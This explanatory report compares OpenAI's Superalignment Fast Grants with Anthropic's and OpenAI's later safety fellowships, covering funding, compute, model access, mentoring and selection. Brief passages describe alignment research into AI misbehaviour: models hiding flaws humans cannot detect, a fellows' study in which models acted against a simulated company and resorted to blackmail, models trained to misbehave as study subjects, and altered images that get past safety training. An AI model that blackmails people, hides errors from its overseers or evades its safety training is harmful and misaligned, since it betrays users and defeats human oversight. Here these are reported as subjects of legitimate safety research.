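# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and company-funded fellowships as recruitment into AI alignment

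## OpenAI's Superalignment team and why AI companies began paying outside researchers

Through its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants program, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paid outside researchers to work on AI alignment. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than people. OpenAI announced the grants on December 14, 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and invited applications from people new to the subject, including graduate students. Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, announced a program for outsiders about a year later. OpenAI dissolved the team behind its grants in 2024 and introduced a different kind of program, closer to Anthropic's, in 2026. With these programs, both companies are betting that they can turn skilled people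 from other fields into alignment researchers by paying them for a few months or a year.

### Learning from human feedback, and where it may stop working

In 2023 developers aligned chatbots mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the chatbot to give answers the reward model scores highly. The method depends on those people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

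People could mostly judge the output of 2023's chatbots, as RLHF requires. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the post that launched the program, gives an example of how this could fail in the future, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether that code is safe to run, so they could not supply the judgment RLHF needs. Questioning the model would not solve the problem because, as Burns (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, people who do not understand the code cannot tell whether the model's account of it is true.

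Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, described a subtler version of the problem in an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. RLHF trains a model to avoid mistakes that people would find, but the goal is a model that also avoids mistakes only it could detect. The two kinds of model look the same as long as people can check the work. Leike acknowledged that this was a forecast. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, did not write code complicated enough to hide anything in, and he said the aim was to solve alignment problems "that we don't really have yet."

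### A team with a four-year deadline

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI far smarter than people. OpenAI used "superalignment" as the name for both this task and the team. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. He told Wiblin that four years was a middle ground, since nobody knew how much time there would be, and that it was ambitious without being hopeless.

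The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, test whether they could trust it, and then run it on a great deal of hardware so that it could work out how to align its more capable successors. Leike hoped to hand over at least 99% of the tasks. The team still needed people because the automated researcher did not exist yet, and when OpenAI tried GPT-4 in the role it was, as Leike told Filan, "just not very useful." Leike reckoned that humans had roughly two years to answer the research questions before the remaining work was mostly engineering.

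The team's other resource was compute, meaning processor time for training and running AI models, or the money to buy it. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date," to be used over the four years. "Secured" covered the hardware OpenAI already had access to and everything it had on order, so the pledge was a fixed amount. One of Wiblin's listeners objected that it might come to look small as OpenAI kept buying more. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, over which it was an increase of much more than threefold. He also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, since other groups at OpenAI might scale up a method once the team had found one. Leike told Filan that the percentage had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts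 about whether OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models.

### Why the team wanted newcomers

Few people were working on alignment. In March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) put the field at about 300 researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 people worked on aligning future, more capable systems. The 300 was another writer's estimate, which Leopold Aschenbrenner found plausible on a generous count, and he extrapolated the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who attended a single conference. Counts also vary with the definition of alignment work. Leike said that summer that his team had about 20 members, but that probably more than 100 people at OpenAI worked on alignment if everyone working on RLHF was included. Rough proportions are enough for the argument, though. If 1% of Aschenbrenner's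 machine learning researchers switched to alignment, the field would more than quadruple.

Recruiting researchers new to alignment would help only if they could contribute quickly, and the team thought they could because of the kind of problem alignment is. Sutskever and Leike called it "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful researchers who had never worked on it that this was the time to switch. Aschenbrenner argued that progress in deep learning had come almost entirely from experiment rather than theory, and that models were now good enough for experiments on alignment too. He was "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory and doubted that mathematical proofs would solve the problem.

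By December the team had a line of research to show, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Burns presented it and told the audience that it needed little compute and felt more like ordinary machine learning than any other direction in alignment he knew of. Someone who didn't care about alignment could still be interested in whether a student can outperform its teacher. Leike suggested to Wiblin that having no background in alignment might even help, because a newcomer would bring a fresh view.

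The schedule also favored people who already had research skills over students who would first have to acquire them. A doctorate takes longer than the two years Leike had set aside for research, and he told Wiblin that anyone thinking of starting a PhD might not have the time and "should just go work on the problem now."

A commenter under Aschenbrenner's post replied that alignment may be impossible even in principle, because people, companies and countries want different things. But OpenAI was attempting something narrower. Aschenbrenner meant getting an AI to reliably do what its operator tells it to do, which leaves open whose instructions those should be. Leike himself raised a difficulty that is harder to dismiss. He told Filan that alignment research consists of running machine learning experiments and deciding which ones are worth running. He said the second part had the most leverage,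 because the problem was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions. Good machine learning researchers already know how to run experiments, but their training doesn't teach them which alignment experiments matter, so any program for newcomers has to provide that judgment or hope they pick it up.

OpenAI funded outside researchers while also hiring its own, and the post announcing the team was in large part a job advertisement. But Leike expected the team to have only about 30 people by the end of 2023 and thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. Nearly all of the team worked in San Francisco and came to the office at least three days a week. A professor with a laboratory elsewhere, or a student halfway through a degree, could not readily join such a team but could take OpenAI's money. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for funding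 outsiders. It wrote that it wanted to "bring new people into the field," which the team's small size suggests it could not do through hiring alone.

### Two designs: the grant and the fellowship

A grant pays people to do research where they already are, while a fellowship takes them out of their usual work for a fixed term and puts them in a cohort with mentors from the company. Program names do not always follow this distinction. OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship, a one-year award for graduate students within the Fast Grants program, was effectively a grant because the students ran their own projects and OpenAI assigned them no mentor.

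On December 9, 2023, Burns promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work on the team's first paper, in addition to $7 million in grants. OpenAI then moved the prize money into the Fast Grants. Researchers receive a prize only after they finish the work, so prizes suit people who already have a salary and a laboratory better than newcomers, who need the money first.

The grant was meant to let a researcher with no alignment background propose a project, with OpenAI paying for time and compute. The call listed the directions OpenAI wanted to fund, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (the use of AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems). Applicants unsure where to begin could start with OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), published on the same day as the call, which came with free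 code for repeating the team's experiments. OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. It hoped to pay students their compute money directly, rather than through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it. Grantees could get help in a Slack group chat with other grantees and OpenAI researchers, and the company planned to arrange office hours. By the end, the newcomer would have a published result in alignment and some acquaintances in the field, and could decide whether to stay.

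This takes little of the company's staff time and leaves researchers free to pursue ideas that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. It also leaves the choice of experiment, which Leike considered hard, mostly to the person with the least experience in the field. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that he was "excited to have made this happen." Nine months earlier, he had harshly criticized small measures, complaining that the existing effort resembled giving a few grants to random laboratories for basic science on vaccines when the situation called for billion-dollar projects. The $10 million in grants was much closer to the scale he had criticized than to the scale he had asked for.

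Anthropic saw the problem slightly differently. When it launched the Anthropic Fellows Program in late 2024, it wrote that plenty of talented researchers and engineers were already interested in AI safety but were "unsure how to pivot into the field." Such people lack direction more than encouragement. Anthropic had already completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

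Anthropic's fellows therefore begin with a mentor. In the current version of the program, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. The fellow then works on it full time for four months, down from six in the original plan. Anthropic planned weekly research meetings, discussion with mentors over Slack, and shared workspaces in the San Francisco Bay Area and London where other safety researchers also work. In the weekly meetings, a newcomer can learn judgment by watching an experienced researcher drop one experiment and insist on another. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author, and it looked for people who wanted to continue doing safety research afterwards. It didn't promise anyone a job, though it noted that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators.

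Anthropic's fellowship program has grown even though mentors' time is scarce. Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the first cohort. By the autumn of 2026 it counted more than 200 since early 2025, some of them from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Fellows who pick a project from a mentor's list give up independence in exchange for mentoring, because they work on the company's questions. Anthropic openly describes the projects as "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities."

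OpenAI's second program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, follows the same design. OpenAI (2026) promised fellows close work with OpenAI mentors and a cohort of peers, with desks in Berkeley at Constellation, a center for AI safety researchers. It expects fellows to produce a substantial piece of research by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The fellowship covers more topics than the Fast Grants did, and its priorities include privacy, ethics and misuse as well as the oversight of AI agents.

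Anthropic's newest program recruits people with doctorates or equivalent experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, rather than machine learning researchers. Anthropic advertised it in the autumn of 2026 in a job posting titled *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which Crawford (2026) shared on a blog about legal academia in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. The fellows will build tests of how well Claude reasons in their disciplines and help to improve it. Only part of this work is alignment, since better legal or economic reasoning also makes Claude a better product. But the company's explanation for the program, that many important questions have "no single checkable answer," is close to the worry about RLHF that led to the Superalignment team in 2023.

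### The programs in order

- **December 14, 2023:** OpenAI announces the Superalignment Fast Grants.
- **Late 2024:** Anthropic announces the Anthropic Fellows Program, with a first cohort planned for March 2025.
- **April 6, 2026:** OpenAI announces the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic takes applications for its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which runs from January 12 to May 8, 2027.

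## What grantees and fellows received: money, compute, model access and mentoring

OpenAI offered two kinds of Fast Grants. According to its announcement, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, while graduate students could apply for the Superalignment Fellowship. The one-year fellowship was worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. The $10 million would have covered 100 ordinary grants at the minimum amount or five at the maximum.

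OpenAI told applicants that a student who needed more compute than the standard award allowed could apply for an ordinary grant instead. The company hoped to continue the student program if the first year went well. It also hoped to pay the research money directly to students, which would avoid the overhead that universities usually charge on research grants, an advantage OpenAI didn't mention. If overhead were 50% of direct costs, for example, $75,000 sent through a university would leave the student $50,000 for experiments.

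Beyond the quarterly emails, OpenAI asked grantees only to "publish or otherwise make publicly available" their results, so they did not have to write a paper. A dataset or code would presumably have counted. OpenAI did not tell applicants how many hours a week they had to work, so a professor could fit a project around teaching. Anthropic expected its fellows to spend 40 hours a week on their research from the first cohort onward, though it was willing to take people who also had coursework.

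### The prize money and Eric Schmidt's share

Burns had promised more than $9 million in grants and prizes combined, so less than $1 million of the $10 million in grants was new money. Most of the increase in grants came from the prize money, which could now pay for a wider range of work, because Burns had offered the prizes only for follow-ups to the weak-to-strong paper.

OpenAI's share of the $10 million is unclear because the company did not say how much came from Eric Schmidt. Yadav posted a notice about the grants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. A commenter replied, without giving a source, that "at least half the funding" came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering the program. The technology news site TechCrunch reported only that "a portion" would come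 from Schmidt, according to *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, Best of AI's summary of the TechCrunch article.

OpenAI's nonprofit arm reported $7,610,333 in grants for 2024, with alignment research among the purposes, in its annual tax filing, *Form 990 (2024)* (2025). The largest grant, $1 million, went to the AI Safety Fund, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, which summarizes a news report. That leaves at most $6.6 million for the Fast Grants in 2024, the year in which applications closed. If OpenAI gave out the full $10 million, at least $3.4 million came from outside the nonprofit arm or was paid in other years.

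Schmidt's contribution does not show up in the nonprofit's 2024 income either. The nonprofit took in only $4,433 in donations that year, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Schmidt could have given the money in 2023, paid grantees himself, or paid OpenAI's for-profit company, and the tax return doesn't show which. The commenter's figure is therefore plausible, but the better sources support only "a portion". Schmidt had committed money to this kind of work alongside OpenAI before. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, a joint announcement from October 2023, lists him among the philanthropists who joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in committing more than $10 million to the same AI Safety Fund.

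The tax records also give a rough idea of the size of the awards. AllMind AI reported that OpenAI's nonprofit gave more than a dozen universities research grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kindora, a website that summarizes charities' tax filings, lists an award to Harvard University for superalignment research and puts the median of the nonprofit's grants at about $110,000. That median includes unrelated grants, such as one to New York University for work on ethics and journalism, so it is not the typical size of a Fast Grant. No grant in 2024 exceeded $1 million, so the nonprofit did not award any laboratory the advertised maximum of $2 million that year, unless OpenAI was paying in installments.

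### Stipends and compute on a yearly basis

In late 2024 Anthropic offered its fellows $2,100 a week for six months, access to benefits, and a shared research budget of about $10,000 a month per fellow. The budget covered compute and payments to people for labeling examples or answering questions. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months, about $15,000 a month for compute, and money for other research expenses. Fellows in Britain get £2,310 a week and those in Canada get 4,300 Canadian dollars, roughly a fifth less than the American stipend at January 2026 exchange rates.

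OpenAI announced a monthly stipend and compute support for its Safety Fellowship but gave the amounts in the application form, not in the announcement. Anthropic pays its Conceptual Reasoning Fellows between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, and its job posting lists no separate research budget.

To make the programs comparable, the table converts payments to yearly amounts by multiplying weekly sums by 52, monthly sums by 12, and four-month sums by 3.

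| Program | Length | Stipend per year | Compute and research money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fellowship, 2023 (OpenAI) | 12 months | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2024 (Anthropic) | 6 months | $2,100 × 52 = $109,200 | $10,000 × 12 = $120,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 (Anthropic) | 4 months | $3,850 × 52 = $200,200 | $15,000 × 12 = $180,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 (OpenAI) | almost 5 months | amount not in the announcement | amount not in the announcement |
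| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, 2027 (Anthropic) | 4 months | $100,000 × 3 = $300,000 to $167,000 × 3 = $501,000 | no separate sum |

Yearly rates are useful for comparing pay, but they can mislead about what each person receives because the fellowships are short. Over its full term, the 2024 version of Anthropic's program paid $54,600 in stipend (26 weeks at $2,100) and provided $60,000 for research. The 2026 version pays about $66,700 in stipend and provides $60,000 for compute. Anthropic raised the monthly compute budget by half but shortened the program by a third, so each fellow had the same total to spend in less time. A Superalignment student received more than a fellow in either version, with $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for research, but over a full year.

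If renting a high-end graphics processor (GPU) costs $3 an hour, the student's $75,000 buys 25,000 hours, enough to run almost three GPUs day and night for a year. An Anthropic fellow's $60,000 buys 20,000 hours, or almost seven GPUs running for four months. Either budget is enough to retrain small and medium-sized models many times and study them closely, but far too small to train a leading model from scratch. Weak-to-strong experiments were a sensible choice for people with these budgets because they need only modest compute.

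Anthropic has probably spent more on its fellows than OpenAI set aside for the Fast Grants. The 200 or more fellows since early 2025 would have cost $23 million to $25 million in total, at $115,000 to $127,000 each in stipend and research money. This estimate assumes that the fellows used their whole budgets, and it excludes staff mentors' time.

Pay also affects who can afford to join. Anthropic aimed its 2024 announcement mainly at "mid-career technical professionals." For many experienced software engineers in San Francisco, $109,200 a year would have been a steep pay cut, with no guarantee of a job after six months. A rate of $200,200 makes the switch easier, and is about twice the $8,400 a month ($100,800 a year) that Constellation, which hosts fellows for both companies, pays in its own Astra program. Astra's empirical researchers get the same compute budget as Anthropic's fellows,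 about $15,000 a month. For a graduate student, even $75,000 was well above what most American doctoral programs paid in 2023.

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellows earn 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as Anthropic's technical fellows, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Seniority is probably part of the reason, since the company pays at a similar rate in its Residency for established technical leaders, which it put at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The schedule may matter too. The fellowship, which Crawford described to law professors as "a four-month paid gig," takes up a whole spring semester, so most of them would need leave from teaching.

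None of these programs makes the researcher an employee of the company. Anthropic told its first fellows that they would "not be officially employed," and the Conceptual Reasoning Fellows will work through an employer of record, an outside firm that formally hires people and handles their pay and taxes. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so they must have or obtain their own right to work in the country where they take part. Astra helps international applicants with visas. Fast Grants recipients could stay where they were, so visas were largely not an issue for them.

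### What outsiders could do with the models

More money lets a researcher run more experiments on openly available models, but it does not provide access to the internals of OpenAI's and Anthropic's proprietary models.

OpenAI's terms gave Fast Grant winners no special access to its models. In its announcement and its answers to applicants, OpenAI did not offer them unreleased models, access to model parameters, or free use of its API, the paid interface through which outsiders can query a model without seeing its internals. Winners could spend their grants on the API like any other customer. Members of the Superalignment team may have helped some grantees informally, but the terms did not entitle them to it.

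For comparison, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months on its publicly available models. A Superalignment student with $75,000 could buy 75 times as much API use but would get no deeper access to the models. Other funders have been more explicit about access. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, later started an AI safety program whose terms include API access from OpenAI and computing support from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

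Outsiders could not use GPT-4 to repeat the experiment that OpenAI was encouraging newcomers to build on, because OpenAI had not released the model's parameters and the grant did not include permission to train it. As Burns described the experiment, the team trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to do a simple language task, and it got a little over 60% of the answers right. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further) on the small model's answers, including the mistakes. With a simple adjustment that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident predictions, GPT-4 got more than 80% right.

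Grantees could run the same kind of experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain, because the student only has to be more capable than its teacher. But open-weight models in early 2024 were weaker than GPT-4, which left a smaller gap between student and teacher to represent the difference between superhuman AI and people. Burns acknowledged that even the original experiment was an imperfect analogy. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, and so may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

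Anthropic was clearer about access from the beginning. In 2024 it wrote that fellows would do all of their projects with public APIs and open-source models. By January 2026 it had loosened this to say that fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure," which allows for exceptions without promising any. OpenAI is stricter. Its Safety Fellowship provides API credits and "other resources as appropriate," but rules out access to the company's internal systems.

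An API is enough for studying what a model does. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows tested whether any of 16 leading models from different developers would act against the interests of a simulated company. The models could send emails and read sensitive information. The fellows needed only to write the scenario and read the models' responses. They could then change one detail, run the scenario again and count how often the behavior recurred. An API also lets outsiders compare competitors' models on equal terms, which is awkward for researchers who have privileged access to only one.

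If a model resorts to blackmail in such a simulation, a researcher with only API access can't find out why by examining the model's internal calculations. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which makes certain training experiments possible, but the company chooses which models to offer and may reject the training data. These restrictions are a particular nuisance for researchers building a "model organism," a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the result.

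Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles. A fellow can read and change the numbers inside the model as it runs, retrain it on anything, and keep every intermediate version. Interpretability research depends on this kind of access. Two of Anthropic's fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on open-source software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach its output, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. A company can evidently teach a method while keeping its own models closed. Money is still one limit, because retraining the biggest open-weight models takes far more than seven GPUs.

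Researchers can't answer some questions with either kind of access, and these are often the ones that matter most for the companies' own products. For example, a researcher may want to know which stage of training caused a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The most direct way to find out is to test copies of the model saved before and after each stage, and to look at the data and the reward model used in between, but only the developer has these. An outsider can train an open-weight model in a similar way and show that such training can cause the problem, but not that it did so in Claude or ChatGPT. Outsiders also can't find dangerous behavior in a model before its release, when the developer could still fix it without affecting users.

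Anthropic makes its most explicit offer of internal access to fellows in the Conceptual Reasoning program, who will get "frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling." Evaluation tooling is software for running tests on models and scoring the answers. With it, a lawyer or an economist can write hard cases and run them on Claude in the form that Anthropic's researchers use. Anthropic also wants fellows to design reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a scoring method that a model can practice on, so some of their work could go directly into training. But Anthropic does not specify in the posting whether the models include unreleased ones, and it does not offer fellows Claude's parameters or training data. A philosopher could test how well Claude handles a moral dilemma and perhaps help to improve it, but would need more access than the posting promises to trace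 the internal cause of a bad answer.

Working from outside also has advantages. Other researchers can check a result obtained with public models, but not one that depends on a company's private software. Fellows can also continue their work afterwards at a university or nonprofit, using the same models and much the same code, whereas skill with Anthropic's internal tools is mostly useful at Anthropic. Work that contains no trade secrets is also easier to publish. OpenAI made publication a condition of the Fast Grants, and Anthropic's technical fellows aim for a paper or other public output, but the only output specified in the posting for Conceptual Reasoning Fellows is "concrete results."

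### A Slack channel or a weekly meeting

OpenAI did not promise Fast Grants recipients a mentor. It had a Slack group, also open to alignment researchers from outside the company, and planned to hold office hours, but both depended on grantees knowing when to ask for help. An experienced researcher from another field may not notice that an experiment has little to do with alignment, even if it runs well. The quarterly email could have revealed this, but possibly only after three months of work.

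Anthropic's fellows and mentors hold weekly research meetings, so the mentor sees the work even if the fellow doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. A four-month fellowship has time for about 17 of these meetings, and the original six-month version had time for about 26, compared with the four emails a Superalignment student sent in a year. For the first cohort, Anthropic named 14 potential mentors for a planned 10 to 15 fellows, and some projects have had more than one mentor. Anthropic credits Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng with mentoring the two fellows whose AI agents found flaws in blockchain software, and the mentors on another project included Owain Evans and Anthropic's Samuel Marks.

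Jan Leike was listed as a potential mentor in 2024, and Collin Burns was listed by January 2026. While at OpenAI, they had contributed to the Fast Grants announcement and offered newcomers a Slack channel. Both were now available at a competitor to supervise newcomers more closely.

Mentoring takes up researchers' time, which budgets don't show. If a mentor spends even two hours a week on each fellow, which is a guess, 200 four-month fellowships take about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work by people who could otherwise be doing alignment research. A Slack group takes far less of their time and can grow with the number of grantees. OpenAI could have doubled the Fast Grants quite easily with more money, but Anthropic can double its fellowship only by finding more researchers who are able and willing to supervise.

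When it announced its Safety Fellowship, OpenAI did not specify how often fellows and mentors would meet. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept remote fellows, but Anthropic's mentors also visit the shared workspaces. Being in the same building makes it easier for newcomers to ask the many questions that seem too small for a meeting.

Some recipients need less attention than this. A professor with a $1 million grant and several doctoral students has run research projects for years and mainly needs someone to discuss the subject with, so a Slack group might be enough. A graduate student usually has an advisor who can catch most technical mistakes. Individual researchers new to the field, who were among those OpenAI had most wanted to attract, stood to lose the most from not having a mentor, because they had no laboratory and no advisor who knew anything about alignment.

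Mentoring will have to work differently for the Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, because they will know more than their mentors about many questions. A machine learning researcher can show a legal scholar how to build a reliable test but can't judge Claude's reading of a statute. Anthropic plans to give each fellow a defined project suited to their background and to start with a week of orientation in San Francisco. It also encourages fellows from the same discipline to work together, so two lawyers could check each other's judgment where their mentor can't.

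## How applicants were chosen

OpenAI accepted Fast Grant applications from December 14, 2023 to February 18, 2024, and kept the form short. It advised applicants to "crisply describe" their background, what they would work on, and why it mattered for alignment. Anything longer could go in a link or an attachment. One person could join several applications, as long as they mentioned the others on the form. OpenAI promised everyone an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

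Some academics had less time to apply because their universities handled the paperwork. At the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), the research office submitted all applications and wanted them by February 9, according to UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*.

### 2,700 applicants for 50 grants

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 Fast Grants applicants, or about 1.9%, according to *Research Highlight*, a profile of one of the winners by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. By comparison, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that a fellowship for doctoral students who study cooperation among AI systems accepted 14 of 240 applicants in 2026, or 5.8%. The Fast Grants figures come from a winner's employer, not OpenAI, and 2,700 may be the number of applications, in which case some people are counted twice.

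OpenAI chose to fund many modest projects over a few large ones. If it spent the whole $10 million, the 50 awards averaged $200,000, which is twice the minimum for an ordinary grant and a tenth of the maximum. The student fellowships would have pulled the average down a little. If 20 of the awards went to students at $150,000 each, the other 30 averaged about $233,000.

The number of applicants is evidence that the call reached newcomers. Even if all of the roughly 300 people in Aschenbrenner's estimate of the alignment field had applied, almost nine in ten applicants would have come from outside it. But those 300 could have filled all 50 places, so newcomers didn't necessarily win any.

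OpenAI has not published how many people read the applications or how long they spent on each, so any figure is a rough estimate. If ten reviewers each spent half of a 40-hour week on the job for all four weeks, they had 800 hours in total, or about 18 minutes per application. If two people read each application, they had about nine minutes each. If the 30 or so people Leike expected on the team by the end of 2023 had all dropped their other work for the four weeks, they would have had an hour and 47 minutes per application.

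Reviewers probably didn't divide their time equally. With the same 800 hours, they could have spent five minutes on each application (225 hours in total), rejected 2,430 of them, and spent the remaining 575 hours on the best 270. Each of those 270 would have received just over two hours, enough to read the proposal properly and look at the applicant's papers. The reviewers may have had somewhat more time than this, since they could start before the deadline, and TTIC dates its professor's award to April 2024, after the promised four weeks were over.

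A reviewer can recognize a good university, a well-known laboratory or a strong list of publications in five minutes, but needs longer to judge whether a stranger's unusual idea is any good. A fast review therefore favors people with visible records, even when the reviewers sincerely want newcomers. OpenAI also advised applicants to describe their background, which tended to favor the same people.

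There are still two good arguments for choosing applicants this way. A short form takes little time to complete, and at these odds nearly all the time applicants spend is wasted. If the 2,650 unsuccessful applicants each spent one eight-hour day, they used 21,200 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. A conventional grant application would have taken several times as long. And since OpenAI assigned grantees no mentor, it had reason to prefer people who had already shown they could finish a research project alone.

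### The winners who can be identified

No full list of winners appears to be public. University web pages and acknowledgments in research papers reveal at least five of the 50 grants.

Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora shared one of the grants. Li had joined TTIC as an assistant professor in the autumn of 2023, and Arora was a professor at Princeton. Both came from deep learning theory, the mathematical study of why neural networks work. Li, for instance, had studied why very large networks do well on new data and how the training method influences which solution a network reaches. Both were experienced researchers but new to alignment. Li had already served as an area chair for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

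Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan acknowledged a Fast Grant in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Their background was in learning theory and weak supervision, which means training models on labels from cheap, unreliable sources. OpenAI's weak-to-strong problem is much the same, with a small model as the unreliable source, so they could move into alignment without leaving their subject. Their paper came out in May 2024, only a month or two after winners would have heard from OpenAI, which suggests they had started before the money arrived. Applicants can more easily be "concrete" about a project that is already under way.

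Yu Meng had worked on training language models. That work is close to alignment, since RLHF is one stage of training, but someone can do it for years without thinking about superhuman AI.

Xiangyu Qi, a doctoral student at Princeton, already had experience in the field. Qi had started in adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can make models fail with doctored inputs or poisoned training data, and had then turned to the safety of aligned models. At a major AI conference in early 2024, Qi and colleagues presented a paper on using altered images to get past a language model's safety training. *Xiangyu Qi*, a biography from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists the OpenAI grant, another fellowship, and talks at several leading conferences.

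The fifth winner appears only as "RS" in the acknowledgments of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which also mention support from Stanford Data Science. The initials match those of Rylan Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, but the acknowledgment alone is not enough evidence to classify this winner.

Of the four grants that can be classified, two went to theorists new to alignment, one to someone from a neighboring subject and one to someone already working on the safety of AI models. OpenAI did fund newcomers, but four grants out of 50 can't show what share of the winners they were. The sample also favors people who work at universities that publicize awards, or who published papers and thanked their funders. A software engineer who won $100,000, worked at home and published only code would probably not appear in it, and OpenAI may have funded several such people or none.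 The sample does show that a newcomer to alignment could be a professor with an excellent reputation in another field, and such people were unlikely to be rejected in a five-minute review.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's first selection criteria also favored people with impressive records. In its announcement of the pilot in late 2024, Anthropic listed a degree from a top program and competition awards as examples of technical excellence. It also looked for research experience and coding speed. But it wrote that it was "just as interested" in people new to AI safety if they had exceptional technical ability and a genuine commitment to the subject.

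Selection has since moved further from credentials. Anthropic now tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or prior machine learning experience. A September 2026 notice to engineering students at the University of Southern California, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (USC Viterbi, 2026), described strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, wrote that relevant work experience still improves an applicant's chances, and that the application includes a résumé, work samples, references and the applicant's reasons for interest.

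Applicants also choose between tracks in AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Not all of these are alignment work. Someone new to alignment who spends four months making models run faster may still be new to it when the fellowship ends.

Constellation manages the applications and interviews for Anthropic. OpenAI also gave applicants to its Safety Fellowship a contact address at Constellation, so Constellation has a part in recruiting for both companies.

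Anthropic describes the process only briefly, as an application and reference check, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Some applicants have published more detail. A blogger who writes as Fail. Learn. Repeat. went through most of the stages in early 2025 and described them in *I failed my Anthropic interview* (2025). Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) collects anonymous reviews from four other applicants, one of whom listed the stages as of September 2025.

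| Stage | Early 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding test | 90 minutes | 90 minutes (if unchanged) |
| Live coding with an interviewer | 1 hour | 55 minutes |
| Practical work with a language model | 5 hours, including a review | 55 minutes |
| Research brainstorm | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Interview about fit with the company | 1 hour | not listed |
| Total | 8 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes |

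The four Glassdoor reviewers and the blogger were all rejected, so they may not be the fairest judges of the process. But they wrote independently, they agree on the main stages, and their accounts fit Anthropic's outline, which makes them good evidence of the format. They are much weaker evidence of why these applicants were rejected, because an applicant sees only part of what the company considers. One London applicant blamed a single failed test case and said their score was above the stated requirement. Anthropic told another applicant that it also weighed references and the written application, so the failed test case may have played no part in the London applicant's rejection.

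The automated test has four levels, and applicants reach the next level only when their code passes every test for the current one. An applicant might have to write a simple file system and add features at each level. Anthropic told one applicant that it would judge only completion, correctness and speed, not how tidy the code was.

A test like this is fairer to unknown people than a quick look at a résumé. An engineer who has never published anything can outscore a professor, and nobody at Anthropic has to recognize their university. The test also costs little because a computer grades it, so the company can test many people and save its researchers' time for those who pass.

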